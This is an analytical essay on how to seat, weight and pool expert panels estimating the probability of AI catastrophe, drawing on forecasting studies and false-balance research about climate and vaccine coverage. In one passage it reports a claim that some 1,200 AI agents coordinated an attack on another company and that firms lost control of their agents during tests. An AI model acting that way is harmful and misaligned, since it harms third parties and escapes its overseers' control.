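If answers vary equally within both camps, with variance *s*², eight optimists and two pessimists give an estimate with a variance of 0.100*s*². Five of each give 0.136*s*², so equal seats make the estimate less precise. But if the pessimists' standard deviation is four times the optimists' (*s*ₒ), the variances are 0.400*s*ₒ² and 0.256*s*ₒ², and five of each is the best division of ten seats. Such a difference is realistic, because the pessimists' first answers in the 2023 debate were far more spread out than the optimists'. With only two pessimists, the average would depend heavily on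 whether the organiser happened to invite the pessimist at 4% or the one at 65%.

The weights are only as accurate as the organiser's estimate of how the field divides. If pessimists could make up anywhere from 10% to 30% of the field, the linear pool could be between 2.9% and 6.7%, and publishing only 4.8% would hide this uncertainty. Surveys of AI researchers leave much of the uncertainty unresolved because so few researchers reply. Weighting also can't supply the answers of people with intermediate views if the organiser has seated only the two extremes.

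Weights also cannot undo the effects of a discussion. Imagine that five optimists and five pessimists talk for two months, after which the optimists have moved from 1% to 3% and the pessimists from 20% to 15%. With proportional weights, their average is 5.4%. Had the panel instead been eight optimists and two pessimists, the optimists might have moved only to 1.5% and the outnumbered pessimists might have dropped to 8%, for an average of 2.8%. The organiser who ran the balanced panel cannot calculate the 2.8%, because reweighting the final answers doesn't show what the experts would have said on a different panel.

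Collecting private answers before the discussion solves part of the problem. The weighted average of those answers estimates what the field thinks now, unaffected by the panel's composition. The organiser can publish it beside the weighted average of the final answers, so that readers can see how much the discussion changed. If the organisers of the 2023 debate had given the camps' medians weights of 80% and 20%, the average would have fallen from 5.1% at the start to 4.1% at the end, almost entirely because the pessimists' median fell.

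### Which rules have forecast best

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules using more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events with known outcomes. The geometric pool was more accurate than the simple average or the median. Multiplying the pooled log odds by a number greater than one, which pushes the odds further from even, improved accuracy again. This adjustment is called extremizing.

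There are two usual reasons for extremizing. Errors tend to pull an average towards the middle, because a forecaster already near 0% or 100% can't err much further outwards. Each forecaster may also know only part of the evidence, so their combined forecast should be more confident than any individual one.

Extremizing an estimate of AI catastrophe would be risky. If the organiser multiplies the log odds by 1.5, the geometric pool for eight optimists and two pessimists drops from 1.9% to 0.27%, well below every panellist's estimate. The adjustment pushes the result away from 50%, as if all the experts had started there and found evidence against a catastrophe. If they instead started from a low probability because catastrophes are rare, the adjustment would count that shared assumption more than once.

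*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) tests whether the quality of forecasters' written reasons can help choose whose forecasts to combine. It pools either all thirty forecasts in a set or only the best twenty or ten by various measures. The median was generally more accurate than the mean, probably because outliers affect it less. Selecting forecasters often improved the mean significantly, but fewer of the selection methods improved the median. Ignoring outliers helps only if they are usually wrong, and optimists and pessimists on AI disagree about that.

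Peng and colleagues provide the most detailed recent test, though their forecasters were language models. They took 70 models' forecasts from ForecastBench, a continuing test of predictions about real events, and combined them in pairs. Both members of each pair were less accurate than the best model in their comparison group. For some rules the weights were equal. For others, the researchers learned the weights from about half of the questions and tested them on the rest. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The results for 1,121 pairs were as follows:

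| Rule | Pairs at least as accurate as both their members | Pairs at least as accurate as the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 61.5% | 4.6% |
| Linear pool, learned weights | 95.7% | 28.1% |
| Geometric pool, learned weights | 91.2% | 7.5% |

With equal weights, the simple average did slightly better than the geometric pool, the reverse of the result for human forecasters in 2014. Learning the weights made far more difference, and the linear pool gained the most from it. The learned weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were too high or too low overall. Adding more models helped little after the third. Nobody can learn weights this way for AI catastrophe, so only the comparison at equal weights is relevant there.

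A rule that clearly scores best on ordinary questions might not be the best one for small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 1.9%, someone who forecasts 4.8% does worse on the Brier score by an average of only 0.0008 per question. The best models in the political comparison groups scored between 0.075 and 0.111, so a mistake that more than doubles the estimated risk would barely change the score. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included some unlikely events, but they did not happen, and when an event does not happen, any rule that gave it a lower probability scores better. For probabilities below 50%, the geometric pool is never higher than the linear pool with the same weights, so it wins every such comparison until one of these events occurs.

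These studies also average their results over many questions, whether the forecasts were close together or far apart. A direct test for split panels would need a large set of questions on which half the forecasters say about 1% and the other half about 20%. For 100 such questions, the expected number of events is 10.5 under the simple average and 4.8 under the geometric pool. The geometric pool would have the better Brier score if seven or fewer of the events happened, and the simple average would if eight or more did. Forecasting tournaments could supply such questions on subjects like elections or epidemics, whose outcomes are known within a few years. The result would show which rule works better for divided forecasters in general, though AI catastrophe could still be an exception.

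## What readers infer from an evenly split panel

An organiser can seat five optimists and five pessimists, weight their answers to match a field that is 80% optimists and 20% pessimists, and publish an average of 4.8%. A reader who sees five experts on each side may still conclude that the field is evenly divided, whatever the organiser intended. This is the false-balance objection to balanced panels.

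Readers who assume the field is split as evenly as the panel may take the midpoint of the two camps' answers as the field's estimate. Some may infer from the even split that a catastrophe is about as likely as not, although even the pessimists put the chance at only 20%.

The objection comes from research on news about climate change. Around 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but many journalists kept giving space to people who denied it, following a professional norm of quoting both sides. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, report that the public estimates the level of agreement at only about 57% to 67%. Psychologists have tested experimentally whether balanced coverage contributes to that gap.

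### A full count beside two comments

The psychologist Derek Koehler gave participants the information they needed to avoid the mistake. In the experiments in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), every participant saw how many experts were on each side of a question. Some also read one comment from each side and were told how Koehler had picked the comments.

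The first three experiments each had between 184 and 281 American participants, who estimated the overall scores of ten films out of 100. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and gave the other five a mixed reception. All participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. Those who also read the most positive and the most negative review distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The last and largest difference came from an experiment in which participants had to rate each review they read, so they could not skip it. In that experiment, the opposed reviews lowered the average estimate for the good films from 88.9 to 84.0.

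For a fourth experiment, Koehler took real answers from a panel of leading American economists. Each of 393 participants saw one of these statements with the economists' answers:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel standards for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
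| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work | 38% | 27% | 36% |

People who also read two opposed comments thought the economists agreed less on the first two statements, and were less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the last two. This pattern was statistically clear but small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement that other factors left unexplained. Koehler also asked how many of twenty further economists would agree with the statement, and on that question alone the effect was too small to rule out chance. The comments may therefore have changed people's general impression of agreement more than their ability to use a count.

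Given this result, if a report states that 80% of the field are optimists and then quotes one optimist and one pessimist, some readers will probably still underestimate the size of the majority. The effect should be modest and should shrink as the field gets closer to an even split. Koehler's participants spent a few minutes on the task and were paid 25 cents, so officials who read a report for their work may make better use of the stated shares.

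Participants also rated the case for using expert opinion as a basis for policy higher when the first comment came from an economist who agreed with the statement (3.25 out of 5) than when it came from one who disagreed (2.87). An organiser who always prints the pessimists' answer first could influence readers in a similar way without changing who is on the panel.

Koehler suggests several possible reasons for the main effect. People may fail to allow for how a comment was selected, as when they judge prison guards in general by one guard, even though they know an interviewer chose him for his cruelty. Two opposed comments may also lead readers to think in two categories and move their estimates towards the middle, or the conflict may make them feel less certain. The experiments did not establish which explanation is right, and each would call for a different remedy.

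### Telling readers about the majority

Cook and his co-authors tested balanced coverage without giving everyone a count. They divided a sample of 714 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a mock news article in which mainstream climate scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists then rejected it. Before the article, some participants read about studies that found 97% agreement, some read how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public, and some read both. Everyone then estimated the level of agreement among climate scientists:

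| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| The balanced article | 63.5% |
| The explanation of staged debates, then the article | 70.0% |
| The 97% figure, then the article | 86.1% |
| The figure and the explanation, then the article | 83.9% |

The balanced article lowered the estimate by 5.4 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. It had no statistically significant effect on whether people accepted climate change or supported policies against it. Putting the 97% figure first had a much larger effect in the other direction, and adding the explanation did not increase that effect.

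These results are compatible with Koehler's. Cook and colleagues compared readers who saw the 97% figure with readers who did not, while all of Koehler's participants saw a count and only some read the comments. Together, the experiments suggest that publishing the share of experts on each side helps readers a great deal, but that opposing comments may reduce the benefit. Cook and colleagues could not measure that reduction, because none of their groups read the 97% figure without the article.

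A correction can also work after readers have seen opposing views. *When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on contrarian views about climate change. These views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a mainstream view appeared alongside them and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Participants who then read a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the mainstream view. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) says the statement emphasised the broader expert consensus. An AI panel that has already published opposing opinions could therefore still improve readers' understanding by adding the share of experts in the field who hold each view, if it knows those shares.

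Balancing a panel may mislead readers less than publishing its unweighted average. Suppose that balance lowered readers' estimate of the optimists' share from 80% to 74.6%, the same 5.4-point drop that Cook and colleagues found for climate. The average risk that readers would infer from the two camps' answers would rise from 4.8% to about 5.8%. If the organisers instead published the balanced panel's unweighted average as the opinion of the field, the figure would be 10.5%, a much larger overstatement. Applying a climate result to AI is speculative, but the comparison suggests that organisers should correct the weights before they consider changing the panel's balance.

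### Six guests on a television programme

Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested whether proportional seats mislead people less than equal seats. They ran three experiments at German universities with 887 participants, mostly students, who watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Some saw three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, while others saw five advocates and one opponent. In the first two experiments one guest spoke for each side, and in the third all six spoke, with the same arguments divided among them.

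The opponents' messages made participants less favourable to vaccination in all three experiments, and a reply from an advocate reduced this effect. The ratio of advocates to opponents made no reliable difference. The first experiment weakly suggested that having five advocates might help if one of them replied, but the next two, each with almost four times as many participants, did not confirm this. More than 80% of participants in those two experiments recalled how many advocates and opponents there were, so inattention does not explain the result.

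This result counts against the expectation that seating eight optimists and two pessimists will keep the minority from misleading readers. What the two pessimists argue, and whether anyone answers them, may affect readers more than how many optimists are on the panel. But Schmid and colleagues measured people's own views about vaccination and did not ask how they thought experts were divided. Proportional seating might still correct readers' impression of how experts are divided without changing their minds about the issue.

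A warning before the programme worked better. In the second and third experiments, some participants first read a short explanation of false balance, without being told whether the coming discussion was an example of it. In the second experiment, this reduced the opponents' influence on all three outcomes and accounted for roughly 2% to 4% of the remaining variation. In the third, it protected participants' intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine, but did not clearly protect their general attitude.

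An AI panel could easily use the same kind of warning, but it helps only if it makes people discount the side that is wrong. The researchers knew which guests were misinforming the audience. An organiser who warns readers against a minority view on AI may not know whether that view is wrong, and may be teaching them to ignore a good argument.

### Whether AI has a majority to misrepresent

The false-balance objection applies in full only when a field has a large majority and there is good reason to think the majority is right. Climate science meets both conditions. The hypothetical field split eighty to twenty has a large majority, but the actual field of AI risk may not.

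In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, about 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If organisers counted those respondents as pessimists and the rest as optimists, a panel of five and five would match the respondents almost exactly. If they instead counted only people at 1% or less as optimists, and still counted people at 10% or more as pessimists, the pessimists would outnumber the optimists by about two to one. Equal seats would then over-represent the optimists, the opposite of the usual complaint. Under Paul Christiano's hypothetical correction for the low response rate, only about 26% of the field would be at 10% or more, so a balanced panel would give pessimists nearly double their share of the field.

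Changing the question can produce a majority as lopsided as the one on climate. The anonymous blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (Intelligibberish, 2026) compares AI Impacts' method with a University College London survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main concern. It argues that asking for the probability of a given scenario steers people towards extreme outcomes, while an open question draws answers such as misinformation, job loss and surveillance. Someone who relied on the open question could object that a balanced panel on extinction gives a 3% minority half the seats, but researchers with other main concerns may still give extinction a substantial probability.

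Some experts also object to the survey questions. Scientific American quotes machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey because it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Thomas Dietterich, another AI researcher, said that almost any answers to some of its questions could support alarming conclusions. If they are right, the survey results are a poor measure of informed opinion and cannot be used to judge whether a panel is falsely balanced.

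The second condition is harder to meet, because a camp's size is weak evidence when its members may share the same errors. One Percent Rule's *AI And The Merchants of Doubt* calls the comparison with tobacco and climate "tempting and treacherous" for a related reason. Tobacco companies spread doubt after scientists knew enough, whereas people are arguing about AI while companies are still building it. A majority could therefore be right about today's systems and wrong about later ones.

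False balance may also affect AI policy differently than it affected climate policy. On climate, an impression of disagreement made the danger look less certain and gave governments a reason to wait. An evenly split AI panel could also give governments a reason to wait, if readers think experts should agree before anyone acts. But if readers had assumed that pessimists were rare, the panel could make the danger look greater.

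### The charge in both directions

Critics have nevertheless alleged false balance in coverage of AI. The most explicit example is Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), in which the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt reviews a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. She objects that the film pairs Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist who she thinks lacks comparable standing. She also complains that the film opens with the worst predictions, rarely challenges them and ends with a call to action from an advocate whose organisation received money for work on existential risk.

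Only part of this complaint is about the number of pessimists. According to Techdirt, the film also interviews technology enthusiasts, critics concerned with present harms, and the heads of three AI companies. Weiss-Blatt's objections to the order of the interviews and the lack of hard questions would still apply if the film had two pessimists instead of seven. Koehler's result on the order of comments gives some support to the objection about order. The objection about questions applies to panels too, because an organiser can seat people fairly and still let one side's claims go unanswered.

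The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that companies were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the public suddenly discovered researchers' estimates of 10%, 20% and higher. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that journalists assumed insiders must know best and barely examined where the insiders' claims came from. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that coverage treats people in the industry as the experts and puts its critics in a "sceptics box". On this view, the problem is who counts as an expert, and giving industry optimists and pessimists equal seats would not solve it.

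The Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) reprints an earlier press extract, which claims that most AI experts see no scientific support for talk of imminent danger to the whole species. That can be true even if half of AI researchers give extinction or permanent loss of control at least a 10% chance, because the question they were asked had no time limit. Critics could therefore fairly accuse the organisers of an evenly split panel of false balance on whether the danger is imminent, but not on whether it exists.

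The evidence does not show that pessimists dominate AI coverage as a whole. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies suggesting that industry leads the coverage and that critical voices and negative angles are far from dominant. These findings fit Prospect's complaint better than Techdirt's, since industry-led coverage can include alarming insiders as well as enthusiastic ones.

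Others think that dismissive optimists get too much respect. In September 2026, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* applied the climate debate's term "deniers" to them. It cited a series of incidents that summer, including one in which some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Scott Alexander criticises one optimist directly in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He calls the psychologist's public writing on AI dishonourable and argues that Pinker repeatedly judged further gains in AI's intelligence implausible before they happened.

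These critics rely more on evidence and the quality of arguments than on a count of experts. That is legitimate, because false balance can involve evidence as well as opinion. But the incidents are much better evidence that companies can lose control of their agents during tests than that AI will cause human extinction. An expert could accept everything The Nation reports about that summer and still answer 1%.

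Critics of both camps use the comparison with climate change. The Nation likens optimists to people who deny climate science, while The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* describes commentators who liken pessimists to climate scientists to dismiss both. If organisers defend their seating by analogy with climate change, some readers are likely to draw the opposite lesson.

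### When a proportional panel makes a dispute look settled

A proportional panel can cause the opposite error. Suppose that a journalist picks two members at random from a panel of eight optimists and two pessimists and quotes them. The chance that both are optimists is

8/10 × 7/9 = 62%.

Most such articles would contain no sign of disagreement. With five optimists and five pessimists, the journalist would quote one person from each camp 56% of the time.

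One of Koehler's film experiments suggests how readers might respond. All the groups saw the same kind of count, and some also read comments. On his scale of perceived agreement, people who saw only the count gave an average of 3.63. The average was 2.53 for those who also read opposed comments, and 4.48 for those who also read two comments from typical reviews, which tended to resemble each other. Similar comments made critics seem more united, and opposed comments made them seem more divided. Some participants may have been rating the comments they had just read instead of all the reviews, so the real distortion may have been smaller in both directions.

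Overestimating expert agreement on climate does little harm, because agreement is nearly complete. Even the group that read the 97% figure guessed only 86.1%, which is still an underestimate. On AI, readers could overestimate agreement, and that could do more harm. The statement "most experts consider catastrophe unlikely" would be true if every expert's estimate were below 50%, but a reader could easily take it to mean that most experts see nothing to worry about. A regulator with a limit of 10% needs to know that a fifth of the field puts the risk at twice that level.

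The harm from this error depends on what readers do next. Readers who wrongly think experts have settled the matter may stop funding tests that could show which camp is right. Those who wrongly think the field is evenly split might pay for unnecessary tests or support a burdensome restriction on weak grounds. Either mistake can be worse, so organisers cannot choose a panel just by asking which one to avoid.

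### What organisers can disclose

The simplest remedy is to state the selection rule, for example: "We invited equal numbers from each camp so that both could argue their case. The panel's composition does not represent the field." This corrects the misunderstanding, but it is probably not enough by itself. Koehler told his participants how he had chosen the comments, but the comments still affected their judgments. He had no comparison group without the explanation, so his results don't show how much it helped.

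Publishing the share of the field that holds each view beside the panel's results has better support. The experiments on climate show that this information can more than offset the effect of a balanced article, whether readers see it before or after the article. Numbers are safer than a phrase like "a minority view". Koehler cites earlier research in which vaguely describing an expert as one of the few who disagreed did not entirely remove the effect. He also cites an experiment on vaccines in which numbers influenced readers' beliefs more when they appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority. An AI report could use a chart of a hundred dots, each representing 1% of experts and coloured by their answer.

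The shares should come with the total number of people they are drawn from. In their second experiment, Cook and colleagues showed people a petition against mainstream climate science with more than 31,000 signatures. The petition reduced acceptance of climate change among strong supporters of free markets. The signatories made up about 0.3% of Americans who had earned science degrees since 1970, and more than 99% of the signatories had no expertise in climate science. An open letter about AI with thousands of signatures has the same weakness if readers don't know how many people could have signed it or what the signatories know about the subject.

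For AI, an exact share would often also be misleading, so the report should give a range, along with the survey's question, date and response rate. Otherwise, the disclosure would correct the false impression of balance but make expert opinion seem more precisely known than it is. Organisers who do not know where the consensus lies cannot use the kind of consensus statement that worked for climate.

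Reporting by camp puts two opposed answers side by side, much as Koehler did, though none of these experiments tested it directly. Organisers could print each camp's size in the same line as its estimate, such as "80 experts: 1%; 20 experts: 20%", so that anyone quoting the estimates also sees the sizes. They should also show the experts in between. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* complains that the public now hears only two opinions: that AI may well kill everyone, and that such warnings are just marketing. Morris (2026), in *VET*, identifies four common narratives about AI: hype, doom, denial and normalcy. If Koehler's "two boxes" explanation is correct, showing the full spread of estimates should make readers less inclined to assume an even split.

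Another remedy is to quote experts in proportion to their numbers but still seat equal numbers from each side for the discussion. A report could include four statements from optimists for each one from a pessimist. Koehler proposes testing this, and it should help if the two-box explanation is right. The vaccination experiments suggest that it would do less to change readers' own beliefs about the risk. It also brings back the danger that readers will stop listening to the minority, so the pessimists' statement would have to include their best argument as well as their estimate.

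Presentation probably matters most for people who are new to the subject. At the Harvard event on AI risk, 60% of those with little prior familiarity raised their risk estimates afterwards and none lowered them, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The few self-described experts who changed their minds all lowered their estimates. People also became more confident on average, even if their estimates stayed the same. The study covered only one event, so it cannot show whether a different mix of speakers would have had a different effect.

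Organisers could test their reports before publishing them. They could give randomly chosen readers a summary of the same evidence from either a balanced or a proportional panel, with or without the shares of optimists and pessimists in the field. Each reader would estimate how many of 100 experts are pessimists, what the experts' average estimate is, and how likely a catastrophe is. The disclosure has failed if readers of the balanced version put the number of pessimists near fifty even though they were told it is twenty. If readers of the proportional version cannot explain why anyone would put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, that version has failed.
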